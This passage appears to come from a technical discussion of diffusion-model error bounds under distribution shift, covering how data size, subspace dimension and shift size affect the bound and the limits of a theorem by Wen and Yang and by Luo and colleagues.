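where the noising process runs from a small time $t_0$ to $T$. More data shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. If the training data lie in a $k$-dimensional linear subspace, $k$ replaces $d$ in the first term, and again the second stays the same. Doubling the size of the shift quadruples its cost, and the same pattern holds for the distribution that the model generates.

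The theorem shows that fitting the training distribution better can't remove the uncertainty about where the data will move. This limit applies when any shift within distance $r$ is possible, so someone who knows the likely direction of the shift could do better. Wen and Yang suggest building such knowledge of the test environment into the generator, but their forecasting experiment didn't try this. The theorem covers one standard noising process and an idealised estimator, and it doesn't analyse an adversary or the predictor that trains against it. Luo and colleagues leave open when networks trained in practice reach the same accuracy as the idealised estimator.
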